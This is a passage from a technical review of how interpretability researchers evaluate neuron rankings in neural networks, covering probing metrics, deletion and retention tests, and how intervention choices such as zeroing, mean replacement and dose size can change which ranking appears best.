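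They turned this into two sanity checks. The missing labels test deletes a random half of the concept's labels, which makes the description too narrow. The extra labels test doubles the number of labels by adding random ones, which makes it too broad. Either change should lower the score of a neuron that matched the original concept. They rescaled every metric to run from 0 to 1. To pass, a metric's score had to fall by more than 0.001 in over 90% of cases in both tests, on real neurons from vision and language models and on simulated ones. The figures below are for real neurons.

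| Metric | Reacts to missing labels | Reacts to extra labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | passes |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% | passes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | passes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | passes |
| Difference between means | 59.8% | 99.3% | fails |
| AUC, concept predicts neuron | 95.0% | 59.2% | fails |
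| AUC, neuron predicts concept | 52.8% | 100.0% | fails |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | fails |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | fails |

Of the 18 metrics tested, only the top five passed. Most of the others failed because concepts are usually rare. Suppose that 1% of words are names of countries. Neuron A has activation 1 on exactly those words and 0 elsewhere. Neuron B has activation 1 on the same words and on just as many unrelated ones. For A, the difference between means is 1. For B, it is 1 − 0.01/0.99, or 0.99, because the unrelated words barely affect the average over the other 99% of words. IoU falls from 1 to 0.5 and correlation from 1 to 0.70. If B's activations are twice as large, its difference between means becomes 1.98 and B ranks above A, while its correlation stays at 0.70.

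This exposes a weakness in Probeless, whose score for a two-valued concept is the difference between means. The weakness matters more for rare concepts such as country names than for tense, where both values are common. The accuracy of a retrained probe has the same weakness. A probe that predicts the concept whenever B is active is right on 99% of words, even though half of its positive predictions are wrong. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this problem by using F1.

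Oikarinen and colleagues stress that passing the checks is a minimum requirement. They also tested the metrics on neurons whose concept is known, such as those in the final layer of a classifier, where each stands for one class. A metric scores 1 if it rates every correct neuron-concept pair above every incorrect one. Correlation scored highest, at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87 and the area under the precision-recall curve at 0.84. IoU and F1 scored 0.81, and the difference between means 0.70. Precision scored 0.80 despite failing the missing labels test, so the checks separate the metrics more sharply than these scores do. Even correlation depends on a fair sample. It failed the extra labels test when half of the inputs were those that activated the neuron most strongly, a common way to reduce labelling.

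In the four-neuron network, correlation with z is 1 for n1 and n2 and 0 for n3 and n4. Unlike the difference between means, correlation gives n1 and n2 the same score. It also gives 0 to n3 and n4, which are uninformative on their own, whereas IoU gave them 1/3. But like Probeless and IoU, it does not capture that n3 and n4 jointly determine z.

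## Used information, tested by changing the top neurons

A probe can read information from a neuron that the network ignores, so probing alone cannot show what the network uses. To test this, an experimenter changes the highest-ranked neurons while the network runs and observes the effect on its output. Scoring the result does not require a probe.

### Deletion and retention

A deletion test changes the top k neurons and leaves the rest alone, so a good ranking leads to a large change in behaviour. A retention test keeps the top k and replaces the rest, so a good ranking preserves the behaviour. Researchers usually read deletion as a test of necessity (the behaviour fails without these neurons) and retention as a test of sufficiency (these neurons can produce the behaviour alone). *Query Circuits* (2025) describes running both tests as standard practice.

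In the four-neuron network, where y = n1 + n3·n4 = 2z, setting neurons to zero has these results:

| Neurons | Output if only these are zeroed (deletion) | Output if only these are kept (retention) |
|---|---|---|
| n1 | z | z |
| n2 | 2z | 0 |
| n3 or n4 | z | 0 |
| n1 and n2 | z | z |
| n3 and n4 | z | z |
| n1 and n3 | 0 | z |
| n1, n3 and n4 | 0 | 2z |

Zeroing n2 changes nothing. Zeroing either n1 or n3 halves the output but doesn't change its sign, so an experimenter who checks only the sign would conclude that neither neuron matters. Zeroing both n1 and n3 reduces the output to zero. Deletion also makes n1 and n3 look equally important. Retention distinguishes them, because n1 can produce the right sign alone, while n3 does nothing without n4.

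Probeless, which ranks neurons by the difference between class means, puts n2 first and n1 second. Deleting its first neuron leaves the output at 2z, while deleting its last, n3 or n4, reduces it to z. At k = 1, deleting from the bottom of the ranking therefore does more damage than deleting from the top, as one would expect if the ranking were reversed. At k = 2 and k = 3, the damage is equal. The attribution ranking puts n2 last and passes the same test. Probing favoured Probeless on this network, so the two kinds of test favour different rankings.

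Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe such dependencies as logic gates. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs any one of them, and each input to an ADDER gate contributes its own share. They prove that the smallest set that fully preserves a behaviour contains every input to the AND and ADDER gates but only one input to each OR gate. The smallest set whose removal destroys the behaviour contains every input to the OR and ADDER gates but only one input to each AND gate. In the example, n3 and n4 form an AND gate, since zeroing either zeroes their product, and an ADDER gate combines that product with n1. Preserving the full output requires keeping n1, n3 and n4, while erasing it requires removing only n1 and either n3 or n4. The order n1, n3, n4, n2 therefore passes the deletion test at k = 2 but the retention test only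 at k = 3.

Large networks have redundancy of this kind too. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, spread over six layers, that promote words starting with a vowel after "an". They measured the effect of a change by KL divergence, which compares the network's original next-word probabilities p with the altered ones p′:

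KL = Σ p(w) log [p(w) / p′(w)]

The score is 0 if nothing changes. Zeroing the six neurons gave a median of 4.99. Keeping those six and zeroing nearly all of the roughly 86,000 other feed-forward neurons in the same layers gave a median of only 0.053. A low score in a retention test could also mean that the layers contribute little to the prediction. Shilov and colleagues ruled this out by zeroing the six as well, which raised the median to 3.15. Both of these last two tests left on four neurons that matter for a large share of all prompts.

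They then tried every subset of the six on 100 prompts, with the rest of those layers still zeroed. The average divergence was 0.06 with all six neurons and stayed between 0.06 and 0.07 when they removed any one of them. Yet keeping only the strongest neuron reduced the divergence from 4.56 to 0.68. A deletion test at k = 1 would show almost no effect from removing that neuron, or any other one of the six, even though the group is necessary.

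Changing the selected neurons may have little effect if neurons outside the set carry the same information. In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, replacing the selected neurons with their averages caused no reliably detectable loss in a probe's accuracy for five of the six text generators, because thousands of correlated neurons remained. The study measured this effect on the probe, not on BERT's own output, but the same thing can happen inside a network. A large effect in a deletion test is therefore stronger evidence that a network uses the selected neurons than a small effect is that it doesn't.

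Even a large effect needs a comparison, since removing almost any large set of neurons does some harm. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, define necessity as the damage beyond that of a random set of the same size and make-up:

Necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the chosen set) / accuracy of the intact model

They also checked whether the damage was specific to the task, using six tasks and five models. For sets of individual neurons, removing a task's own set hurt performance on that task far more than removing another task's set. For sets of whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, it hardly mattered which task's set they removed, and with one of their two attribution methods the difference averaged 0.7 percentage points. A deletion test on a single task would have shown that these larger components were important for that task,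 but not that they were important for the other tasks too.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, put the two tests on a common scale:

Score = (result with some neurons replaced − result with all replaced) / (result of the intact model − result with all replaced)

A perfect set scores 1 when kept and 0 when removed. In the four-neuron network, n1 scores 0.5 in both cases. On subject-verb agreement, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B came close to perfect scores on both tests. Arora and colleagues used the scores to compare two attribution rankings, which shows that the tests work for rankings as well as single sets.

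### Antverg and Belinkov's interventions

Dalvi and colleagues were already zeroing neurons in 2018, starting from the top or the bottom of a ranking. For rankings of general importance, they zeroed neurons inside the network and measured translation quality or how well the model predicted text. For rankings tied to a concept, they zeroed the probe's inputs instead.

Antverg and Belinkov applied the test to concepts inside the network. They changed the top k neurons of every word that had the attribute in question at layer 2, 7 or 12 of multilingual BERT, then ran the remaining layers. They didn't mask any words, so the model mostly reproduces the word it was given when no neurons are changed. They used the same seven rankings as in their probing experiment, including the reversed and random ones.

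They scored the output in two ways. The first, the error rate, is the share of predictions that differ from the original word. A high rate shows that the network was using the changed neurons, but not what it was using them for. The second score checks whether the effect is specific to the attribute. It is the share of all predictions that have the correct lemma (the dictionary form of the word) but the wrong value of the attribute. If the attribute is tense, "makes" turning into "made" counts. "Make" does not count because the tense is the same, and "prepared" does not count because the lemma is different.

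The experiment used spaCy, an automatic language analyser, to identify lemmas and attribute values, which restricted it to English, Spanish and French. It covered eight combinations of language and attribute at three layers each, or 24 cases per model.

The first intervention, ablating neurons to zero, had very little effect. In most cases the researchers could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without raising the error rate. When errors did appear, they were rarely of the intended kind. The model mostly predicted common words such as "and" and "if", and once 600 to 700 neurons were zeroed, it mostly predicted meaningless punctuation. No ranking clearly outperformed the others, and in some cases a reversed ranking did better than the original.

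The second intervention, which they call translation, has nothing to do with translating languages. It moves each of the top k neurons towards the average activation of another class:

h_i ← h_i + α_i (q_i(z′) − q_i(z))

Here h_i is the activation of neuron i, z is the word's actual value (say, present tense), z′ is the target value (past tense), and q_i is the neuron's average activation over the training words with a given value. The coefficient α_i is β for the first neuron in the ranking and falls on a logarithmic scale to 0 for the last. Antverg and Belinkov tried values of β from 1 to 12 on separate development data and chose 8. Lower values produced few of the intended errors, and higher values produced more of them but also more errors of every other kind.

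With β = 8, the shift is large. If the top-ranked neuron averages 0.2 in the present tense and 0.5 in the past, the intervention adds 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 to its activation, raising it far above the past-tense average. The test therefore shows whether a large shift along the class difference changes the word as intended, but not what the network would do with an ordinary past-tense activation.

Translation worked much better than zeroing. For Spanish gender in layer 2, translating the top 50 Probeless neurons changed 49% of the words, and 37% of all predictions had the correct lemma with the wrong gender. Zeroing the same neurons gave an error rate of 1%, with no errors that had the correct lemma and the wrong gender. The translation result shows that these neurons affect the output, so the null result from zeroing was not evidence that the network doesn't use them.

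The intended errors increase with k up to a point and then level off or fall slightly, while other errors continue to accumulate. Antverg and Belinkov call this point the saturation point and define it as the first point followed by two steps that each raise the share of intended errors by less than 5% of its previous value. A good ranking reaches this point with few neurons and has a high share of intended errors there. The table gives both values, with the number of neurons in brackets.

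| Attribute | Layer | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 2 | 0.39 (60) | 0.26 (150) | 0.38 (30) |
| English tense | 7 | 0.37 (50) | 0.34 (70) | 0.34 (30) |
| English tense | 12 | 0.51 (60) | 0.41 (120) | 0.46 (30) |
| Spanish number | 2 | 0.28 (110) | 0.19 (100) | 0.35 (60) |
| Spanish number | 7 | 0.26 (50) | 0.20 (40) | 0.25 (30) |
| Spanish number | 12 | 0.23 (150) | 0.16 (140) | 0.40 (80) |
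| Spanish gender | 2 | 0.29 (50) | 0.25 (80) | 0.37 (50) |
| Spanish gender | 7 | 0.29 (50) | 0.31 (50) | 0.33 (30) |
| Spanish gender | 12 | 0.26 (130) | 0.16 (110) | 0.35 (60) |

Linear has the higher share for English tense in every layer, but Probeless gets close with about half as many neurons. Probeless leads in five of the nine rows and never needs more neurons than the others. Over all 24 cases, Probeless has the highest share in 19, Linear in five and Gaussian in none.

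This nearly reverses the probing results, in which Probeless usually trailed the other two. Antverg and Belinkov take the reversal as further evidence that the Gaussian method did well in probing because its classifier memorises well. That is a plausible explanation for the method's accuracy with its own probe, but it does not explain why a linear probe also did better with the Gaussian ranking when k was small. A simpler explanation is that the neurons that best predict an attribute are not always the ones that change it.

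Two facts qualify Probeless's lead. Its neurons also caused more unintended errors, 12 of the 49 percentage points in the Spanish gender example, so they seem to serve other purposes too. And the intervention moves each neuron in proportion to the difference between class means, the same quantity Probeless ranks by. Some attributes were hard to change with any ranking, such as English number, for which the highest share in any layer was 0.17.

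In XLM-R, the other multilingual model, the separation was weaker. Probeless had the highest share in 11 of the 24 cases and Linear in eight, and they tied in the other five. Linear's largest lead was for English tense in layer 7, at 0.34 against 0.09. To help decide between the two methods, Antverg and Belinkov repeated the experiment on three models that each handle one language. Probeless came first in 13 cases, Linear in seven and Gaussian in two, with two ties. Probeless is therefore usually ahead, but it is ahead by much only in multilingual BERT, and results from neighbouring layers of one model are hardly independent. Gaussian's low rank is more consistent across models than the order of the other two.

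### An audit with seven rankings

In *Faithfulness to Refusal* (July 2026), Eswar, Seth and colleagues ran a larger comparison on newer models, changing weights instead of activations. A neuron row is one row of a weight matrix, and it produces one number in the output of a linear step. Setting the row to zero makes that number zero for every input. The researchers pooled the rows from all attention and feed-forward blocks into a single ranking, which for LLaMA-3.1-8B contains 1,376,256 rows.

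It compared seven rankings, which it calls selectors:

- **Random** gives each row a random score and averages the results over three runs.
- **Magnitude** averages the absolute weights in the row and needs no data.
- **Wanda** multiplies each absolute weight by the typical size of its input, then adds up the products.
- **MeanActivation** averages the absolute size of the row's output.
- **LRP**, or layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with a score at the network's output and distributes it backwards, layer by layer.
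- **IG**, or integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a path that starts from zero, here in 16 steps.
- **Consensus** averages a row's positions in the LRP and IG rankings.

The audit covered three LLaMA 3 models, with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, plus Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. This part ranked rows by their importance for predicting text in general, not for a concept. A second part adapted the method to refusal. Rankings that need data used 128 short passages from Wikipedia.

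The outcome measure was perplexity on other Wikipedia text. For a text of T tokens (words or pieces of words), it is

Perplexity = exp[−(1/T) Σ log P(token | preceding tokens)]

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10. Lower is better. The intact LLaMA-3.1-8B has a perplexity of 10.6.

Eswar and colleagues zeroed rows from each end of every ranking, in steps of 5% up to 90%. Zeroing the least important rows is a retention test, because it keeps the top of the ranking, and perplexity should stay low. Zeroing the most important rows is a deletion test, and perplexity should rise sharply. Eswar and colleagues use different terms, calling top rows "sufficient" when zeroing them is enough to produce the effect. They say they do not test necessity, but their appendix describes high perplexity in the deletion test as good identification of necessity.

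These are the results for LLaMA-3.1-8B with 30% of the rows zeroed. The last column is the second perplexity divided by the first, calculated here from the audit's figures.

| Ranking | Perplexity, least important zeroed | Perplexity, most important zeroed | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 762,000 | 645,000 | −117,000 | 0.85 |
| Magnitude | 1,050,000 | 2,030,000 | 976,000 | 1.9 |
| Wanda | 360,000 | 976,000 | 616,000 | 2.7 |
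| MeanActivation | 140,000 | 931,000 | 791,000 | 6.7 |
| LRP | 830 | 8,320,000 | 8,320,000 | 10,000 |
| IG | 98 | 1,400,000 | 1,400,000 | 14,300 |
| Consensus | 66 | 1,540,000 | 1,540,000 | 23,300 |

The three attribution rankings are far better than the others at finding rows the model can do without. Which of the three is best depends on the summary statistic. Eswar and colleagues use the gap, the second perplexity minus the first, which is by far the largest for LRP, at 8.3 million. The ratio of the two perplexities is largest for Consensus, at about 23,300, and LRP comes third at about 10,000.

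The gap is a poor summary here because it almost ignores the first column. If LRP's least important rows were as damaging as MeanActivation's, its perplexity in that column would rise from 830 to 140,000, but its gap would shrink by less than 2% and still be the largest. The ratio responds to proportional changes in either column. Because perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, the logarithm of the ratio is the difference between the two losses, which is 9.2 for LRP, 9.6 for IG and 10.1 for Consensus.

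At this scale, differences in the second column are also weak evidence of how well a method ranked the rows. The LLaMA 3 models choose among about 128,000 tokens, so uniform guessing would give a perplexity of about 128,000. At 1.4 million or 8.3 million, the model is worse than guessing. Eswar and colleagues advise reading the most extreme values only as a sign that the model has collapsed.

The choice of statistic changes the winner in three of the five models at 30%:

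| Model | Largest gap | Largest ratio | Lowest perplexity, least important zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | LRP | LRP | Consensus (149) |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | IG | Consensus | Consensus (120) |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | LRP | Consensus | Consensus (66) |
| Qwen3-8B | Magnitude | Consensus | Consensus (187) |
| Gemma-3-12B | IG | IG | IG (135) |

Qwen3-8B is the clearest case against using the gap to choose a method for removing unneeded rows. Magnitude has the largest gap, 1.65 billion, but zeroing the rows it ranks as least important raises perplexity from 18.6 to 7.4 million, which makes the model unusable.

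The method that wins on the gap also changes with the share of rows zeroed. In LLaMA-3.1-8B it is Consensus at 20%, LRP at 30% and IG at 35%. The ratio is steadier, with Consensus first at every step from 5% to 40% except 35%, where IG leads. But the ratio isn't precise enough to rank methods that score close together. A random ranking doesn't order rows by importance, so its ratio should be 1, yet in this model its two perplexities differ by a factor of 3 at 25% and by a factor of 56 at 5%. At 30%, Consensus leads LRP by a factor of only 2.3.

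Eswar and colleagues defend the gap by arguing that zeroing so many rows disrupts the network equally at both ends of the ranking, so the disruption cancels in the subtraction. This is their answer to the problem that led Hooker and colleagues to retrain, which is that a damaged network behaves unpredictably. The subtraction would work if the disruption added a fixed amount to perplexity, but the results for the random ranking suggest that it doesn't. On Gemma-3-12B, the random ranking's gap is −3 billion, while LRP's is only 2.4 million, so by this measure LRP's success would be lost in the noise. In ratios, LRP scores about 4,700 and Random about 0.05.

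Another experiment shows why deleting the top 30% reveals so little about a ranking. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, ranked neurons by how much their activations changed when noise was added to the input, then zeroed them one at a time from the top. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a close relative of the audited model, zeroing five neurons was enough to raise perplexity from 10.9 to 1.48 million. The audit reached similar values with IG and Consensus by zeroing about 413,000 rows. Once the deleted set includes a few indispensable units, the order of the rest hardly affects the result.

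The collapse was also sudden. Qin and colleagues identified four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and tested every combination. Zeroing any one of them raised perplexity from 17.9 to at most 18.5, and zeroing any three raised it to at most 24.9, but zeroing all four raised it to 1.59 million. Neurons n1 and n3 in the four-neuron network follow the same pattern, since the output keeps its sign until both are removed. This ranking would have looked unremarkable in a deletion test that stopped at three neurons. Qin and colleagues measured damage as the logarithm of the ratio of perplexity after zeroing to perplexity before, so a few enormous values could not dominate their scores as they dominate the gap.

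The retention end is more informative, but at 30% the models there barely work either. The audit also measured accuracy on eight question-answering and language tasks. The intact LLaMA-3.1-8B averages 0.671. With the least important 30% of rows zeroed, it averages 0.392 under Consensus, 0.383 under IG, 0.292 under LRP and 0.316 under Random. LRP's perplexity is about 900 times lower than Random's, but its task accuracy is no higher. With 10% zeroed, accuracy is about 0.58 under both IG and Consensus, compared with 0.325 under LRP and 0.313 under Random.

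Zeroing a smaller share of rows can also reverse the order between families of rankings. In Gemma-3-12B, zeroing the 10% of rows that Wanda or MeanActivation ranks lowest leaves perplexity at 19.0 and average accuracy unchanged, while doing the same with the attribution rankings raises perplexity to between 36 and 57. At 20%, perplexity is 7.9 million with Wanda and 39 trillion with MeanActivation, the two worst results of the seven, and 71 with IG.

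## How the choice of intervention can decide which ranking wins

An intervention test rates a ranking as better if changing its neurons produces a larger intended effect. This comparison is fair only if the experimenter changes each ranking's neurons by a comparable amount and the new activations are neutral with respect to the concept. The network must also stay in its normal working range, and other components must not compensate for the change. Finally, changing random neurons in the same layers must not produce the same effect. Published comparisons often fail to meet at least one of these conditions, which can change the order of two rankings.

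### Unequal doses

In Antverg and Belinkov's translation test, where Probeless usually did best, the experimenter shifts each of the top k neurons in the direction of another class's average. Take an attribute with two values, and let d be the absolute difference between a neuron's averages for the two values. The total size of the shift is

T_k = α_1 d_1 + α_2 d_2 + … + α_k d_k

where d_j belongs to the neuron in position j of the ranking. The coefficients fall from 8 to 0 with position and are the same for every ranking, so the totals differ only because the rankings put different neurons in each position.

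Probeless sorts neurons by d. Its top k therefore contains the k largest differences, and the largest coefficients go to the largest of them. No other order can give a higher total. Replacing one of the k neurons with one from further down brings in a smaller d. Exchanging the neurons in positions i and j, with i above j, changes the total by −(α_i − α_j)(d_i − d_j), which is never positive. The same argument works for the squares of the terms, and so for the length of the shift as a vector. Probeless thus receives the largest shift at every k, whether or not the network uses its neurons. (With more than two values the guarantee lapses, because Probeless adds up the differences over all pairs of values while each shift uses only one pair.)

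Gaussian may be at the greatest disadvantage. Multiplying a neuron's activations by ten does not change how well a Gaussian classifier can predict from it, so the method can rank a neuron first even if its class averages are very close in absolute terms. If the top Gaussian neuron's averages are 0.1 apart and the top Probeless neuron's are 0.6 apart, the test shifts the Gaussian neuron by 0.8 and the Probeless neuron by 4.8. Such small shifts could partly explain why Gaussian never came first in multilingual BERT.

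Antverg and Belinkov found that translating the top neurons of the reversed rankings did not affect the output, and took this as evidence that the rankings were consistent. The same arithmetic weakens this evidence for Probeless, because its reversed ranking starts with neurons whose class averages barely differ, so translation barely changes their values. The output would have stayed the same even if the network depended on those neurons.

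This argument is an analysis of the published protocol and does not seem to have been published itself. It is not a full explanation, because Probeless has the same advantage in XLM-R, yet its lead over Linear was much smaller there. A large change to a neuron also has no effect if the network's output does not depend on that neuron. In the four-neuron network, a coefficient of 8 moves n2, which Probeless ranks first, by 48, but the output stays at 2z. Moving n1 by 16 changes the output to −14z.

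A fairer test would give every ranking a shift of the same size. For each ranking and each k, let v be the vector of class differences for the top k neurons, with zeros elsewhere. The experimenter scales v to a fixed share c of the length of the hidden vector h and adds it:

h′ = h + c‖h‖ v/‖v‖

Rankings can then differ only in the direction of the shift. (If v is zero, as it is for n3 and n4, translation cannot test those neurons at any dose.)

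Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, used this kind of scaling to compare models rather than rankings. Their audit covers 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They steered each model towards a concept such as Paris by adding a direction to its hidden vectors. The direction was the average hidden vector for sentences about Paris minus the average for neutral sentences. With a fixed coefficient in raw units, the effect seemed to grow steadily over five Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But the raw direction was between 12% and 27% as long as the hidden vector, with no clear relation to model size, so the models received different doses. After they equalised the dose and chose the layer and strength on held-out concepts, the effect rose by 0.31 per doubling of model size, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.73, which includes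 zero.

The trend was no longer significant, although the interval is still consistent with a moderate one. Changing how the output was scored also removed the trend in raw units at a fixed layer and strength, so unequal doses were not its only cause. It appeared only when raw units, the original score and fixed settings were combined.

Matching the dose at a single strength is not enough, because Wu and colleagues found that the effect rises with the dose, peaks and then declines. At any one strength, one ranking could be near its peak while another is past it. Antverg and Belinkov chose one coefficient for all rankings. It would be safer to compare the whole curve for each ranking, or the effect at each ranking's best strength, with that strength chosen on separate data.

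Wu and colleagues also concede that shifts of equal length may not affect the computation equally. Multiplying a neuron's activation by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's function unchanged, but a shift of the same length then has a tenth of the effect. Measuring each neuron's shifts in its own standard deviations removes this problem, though it can exaggerate shifts in neurons that hardly vary. If a ranking wins with both raw and standardized shifts, the choice of unit is unlikely to explain the result.

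The closest published check on dose comes from *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), a study of language-specific neurons. It replaces each selected neuron's activation with the neuron's average over the other languages, so it too shifts neurons by the gap used to select them. To test whether the size of the shift explained the damage, the researchers shifted random neurons from the same layers by the same number of standard deviations, between 1.6 and 2.2. In Llama-3.1-8B, shifting the selected neurons raised the model's loss on the target language by 1.198 on average, while shifting the random neurons raised it by 0.013, or by 0.006 at half the dose. A large shift is therefore not sufficient for a large effect. However, the control does not equalise the dose between rival rankings.

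*Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) separates the size of the change from the rank of the weight more directly. It sorts the individual weights of an image classifier into bands by absolute size, then compares removing the weights in a band, shifting them all by the same amount, and shifting them in proportion to their size. A comparison of neuron rankings could use the same design.

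### What to put in a neuron's place

Zeroing a neuron, replacing it with its average and swapping in its value from another input may seem like three ways of removing the same information. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put them on one scale. Let a be the neuron's activation on an input and a′ its activation on a paired input of the opposite class, with midpoint m = (a + a′)/2. Setting the neuron to a value v then amounts to a dose of

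λ = 2(m − v)/(a′ − a)

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the classes, and −1 is a full swap, or counterfactual replacement.

Suppose a neuron has activation 2 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so the neutral value is 1.5. The dose of an intervention is the factor by which it multiplies the neuron's deviation from neutral, so swapping the two activations is a dose of −1. Zeroing the neuron is a dose of −3 on the true statement, which goes far beyond a swap, and +3 on the false one, which triples the existing signal. Replacing the activation with its dataset average is neutral only if the classes are balanced. If 90% of the statements are true, the average is 1.9 and the dose on a true statement is 0.8, so most of the signal remains.

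Swapping avoids these problems but depends on the partner. In the four-neuron network every neuron averages zero, so zeroing and averaging are the same. A partner input has the opposite concept, −z, but its coin u can be the same or different:

| Neurons changed | Zero or average | Swap, partner has the same coin | Swap, partner has the opposite coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| n1 | z | 0 | 0 |
| n2 | 2z | 2z | 2z |
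| n3 | z | 2z | 0 |
| n4 | z | 0 | 2z |
| n1 and n3 | 0 | 0 | −2z |
| n1 and n4 | 0 | −2z | 0 |
| n1, n3 and n4 | 0 | −2z | −2z |

Swapping n1 alone cancels the output. Only swapping n1, n3 and n4 together reverses it regardless of the partner's coin. If all partners have the same coin as the original, n3 never changes and looks unused, so a ranking that starts with n1 and n4 beats one that starts with n1 and n3. If the partners have the opposite coin, the ranking that starts with n1 and n3 wins. Zeroing neurons instead of swapping them gives the two rankings the same score.

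Zeroing can also credit a neuron with a concept it has nothing to do with. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 feed-forward neurons in Qwen3-0.6B whose removal most affected its answers to two-option questions about capital cities. Zeroing them reduced the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong options by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. The neurons also passed other common checks, as their effects added up almost perfectly and carried over to new questions.

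But replacing the 12 activations with their values from questions about other capitals, or with their average over such questions, barely changed the answers. The activations were nearly constant: they typically deviated by 0.12 from an average of about 2.5 in magnitude. The model needed this constant signal, but there was no sign that it encoded anything about the particular question. If the four-neuron network multiplied n3·n4 by a fifth neuron that always equals 1, zeroing that neuron would likewise halve the output, even though the neuron encodes nothing about z. A deletion test that zeroes neurons would therefore rank it equal to n1.

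The study of language neurons shows the opposite failure, in which zeroing misses neurons that matter. It compares two ways of finding them. LAPE, an earlier method by Tang and colleagues, looks at how often a neuron's activation is positive in each language. The new method compares the full distributions of activations and selects neurons for which one language overlaps little with the others. The overlap between languages with densities p and p′ is

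S = ∫ min(p(a), p′(a)) da

which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for separate ones. These are the increases in loss on the target language in Llama-3.1-8B, with each method's neurons either set to zero or replaced with their average over the other languages:

| Target language | LAPE, zero | LAPE, average | Overlap method, zero | Overlap method, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.011 | 1.466 |
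| Spanish | 0.066 | 0.075 | 0.165 | 1.843 |
| French | 0.121 | 0.141 | 0.297 | 1.208 |
| Indonesian | 0.239 | 0.336 | 0.419 | 0.605 |
| Vietnamese | 0.406 | 0.918 | 0.881 | 1.662 |
| Japanese | 1.724 | 2.169 | 0.834 | 1.596 |
| Chinese | 0.280 | 0.332 | 0.006 | 0.009 |

For English, replacing the overlap method's neurons with their average activations on other languages does about 130 times more damage than setting them to zero. For LAPE's neurons, both interventions do the same small amount of damage. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* attributes this to where the activations lie. On English text, the overlap method's English neurons average within about half a standard deviation of zero, and 70% of them have a negative average. Setting them to zero therefore hardly changes them, whereas using the average for other languages shifts them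 by about 1.6 standard deviations.

That explanation does not work for Spanish, where the damage rises elevenfold, from 0.165 to 1.843, although the two interventions move the neurons by nearly the same distance on average (1.98 and 2.05 standard deviations). An average over 616 neurons could hide a few that the two interventions move by very different distances, but the reason is still unknown.

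Switching the replacement value between zeros and averages changes the size of a method's lead more often than it changes the winner. Across three models and seven languages, the same method does more damage with both values in 18 of 21 comparisons. The exceptions are Japanese in SmolLM3-3B and French and Spanish in Qwen3-4B, and the French difference is tiny with either value. The methods also select different numbers of neurons, such as 61 and 188 for English, so the table does not compare the rankings at equal k.

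Replacing activations with zero suits LAPE, which counts positive activations as active, while replacing them with an average over other languages suits a method that selects for differences between distributions. The researchers used averages for both methods in their main results, after checking that LAPE did no worse with them. They also report results for both interventions, which is more informative than choosing one that favours either method.

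Wu and colleagues kept the intervention fixed and changed the ranking. They zeroed the top neurons for Chinese or English and measured the loss on both languages. When they ranked neurons by gradient times activation, zeroing the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models, but zeroing the English neurons hurt English significantly more than Chinese in only five. On nine models they also ranked neurons by how strongly they respond to each language. With this ranking, the effect was significant in seven models for Chinese and in seven for English.

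Wu and colleagues say the asymmetry reverses, but by these counts it disappears. Either way, the claim that Chinese is easier to localise than English came partly from the ranking method. Zeroing may also have contributed, since it had little effect on English neurons in the other study. This is only a possibility, because the two studies measure neurons at different points inside the feed-forward layer, but Wu and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with averages instead of zeros.

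### Activations the network never produces

A network trained on ordinary activations can behave unpredictably on others, which is why Hooker and colleagues retrained their image classifiers. The dose scale shows how far translation departs from the ordinary range. Moving a neuron from its own class average by α times the difference between the averages is a dose of

λ = 1 − 2α

A coefficient of 1 gives −1, a full swap, while Antverg and Belinkov's coefficient of 8 gives −15. Ahmad and colleagues found that the response was approximately linear between −1 and +1, the range of natural activations in their setting, and leveled off beyond −1. A linear rule fitted inside that range would therefore predict the response at −15 poorly.

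In the four-neuron network, swapping n1 can at most cancel the output, because n1 is always +1 or −1. A coefficient of 8 sets n1 to −15z, which reverses the output. The reversal shows that n1 has a path to the output, but n1 can't reverse the output at the values it takes when the network runs normally.

Large interventions also damage language models in ways a narrow score can miss. Wu and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B for a two-sentence everyday story while steering it towards Paris. With a shift of 0.2 times the length of the hidden vector, the model wrote a fluent story with a view of the Eiffel Tower. At 0.35, it produced little except repetitions of "Parisian", "Paris" and "France". A score that counted only words about Paris would be higher for the second text. Antverg and Belinkov guard against this by counting unintended errors separately.

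Smaller interventions reduce the risk but also change what the test measures. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) replaces the sizes of a neuron's weights with their average and keeps their signs. Relative to zeroing the weights, the length of this change is

standard deviation of |w| / root mean square of w

For weights that follow a bell curve centred on zero, the ratio is about 0.6. The test measures how much the differences in size between the weights matter, so a neuron whose weights are all the same size scores zero, however much the network depends on it.

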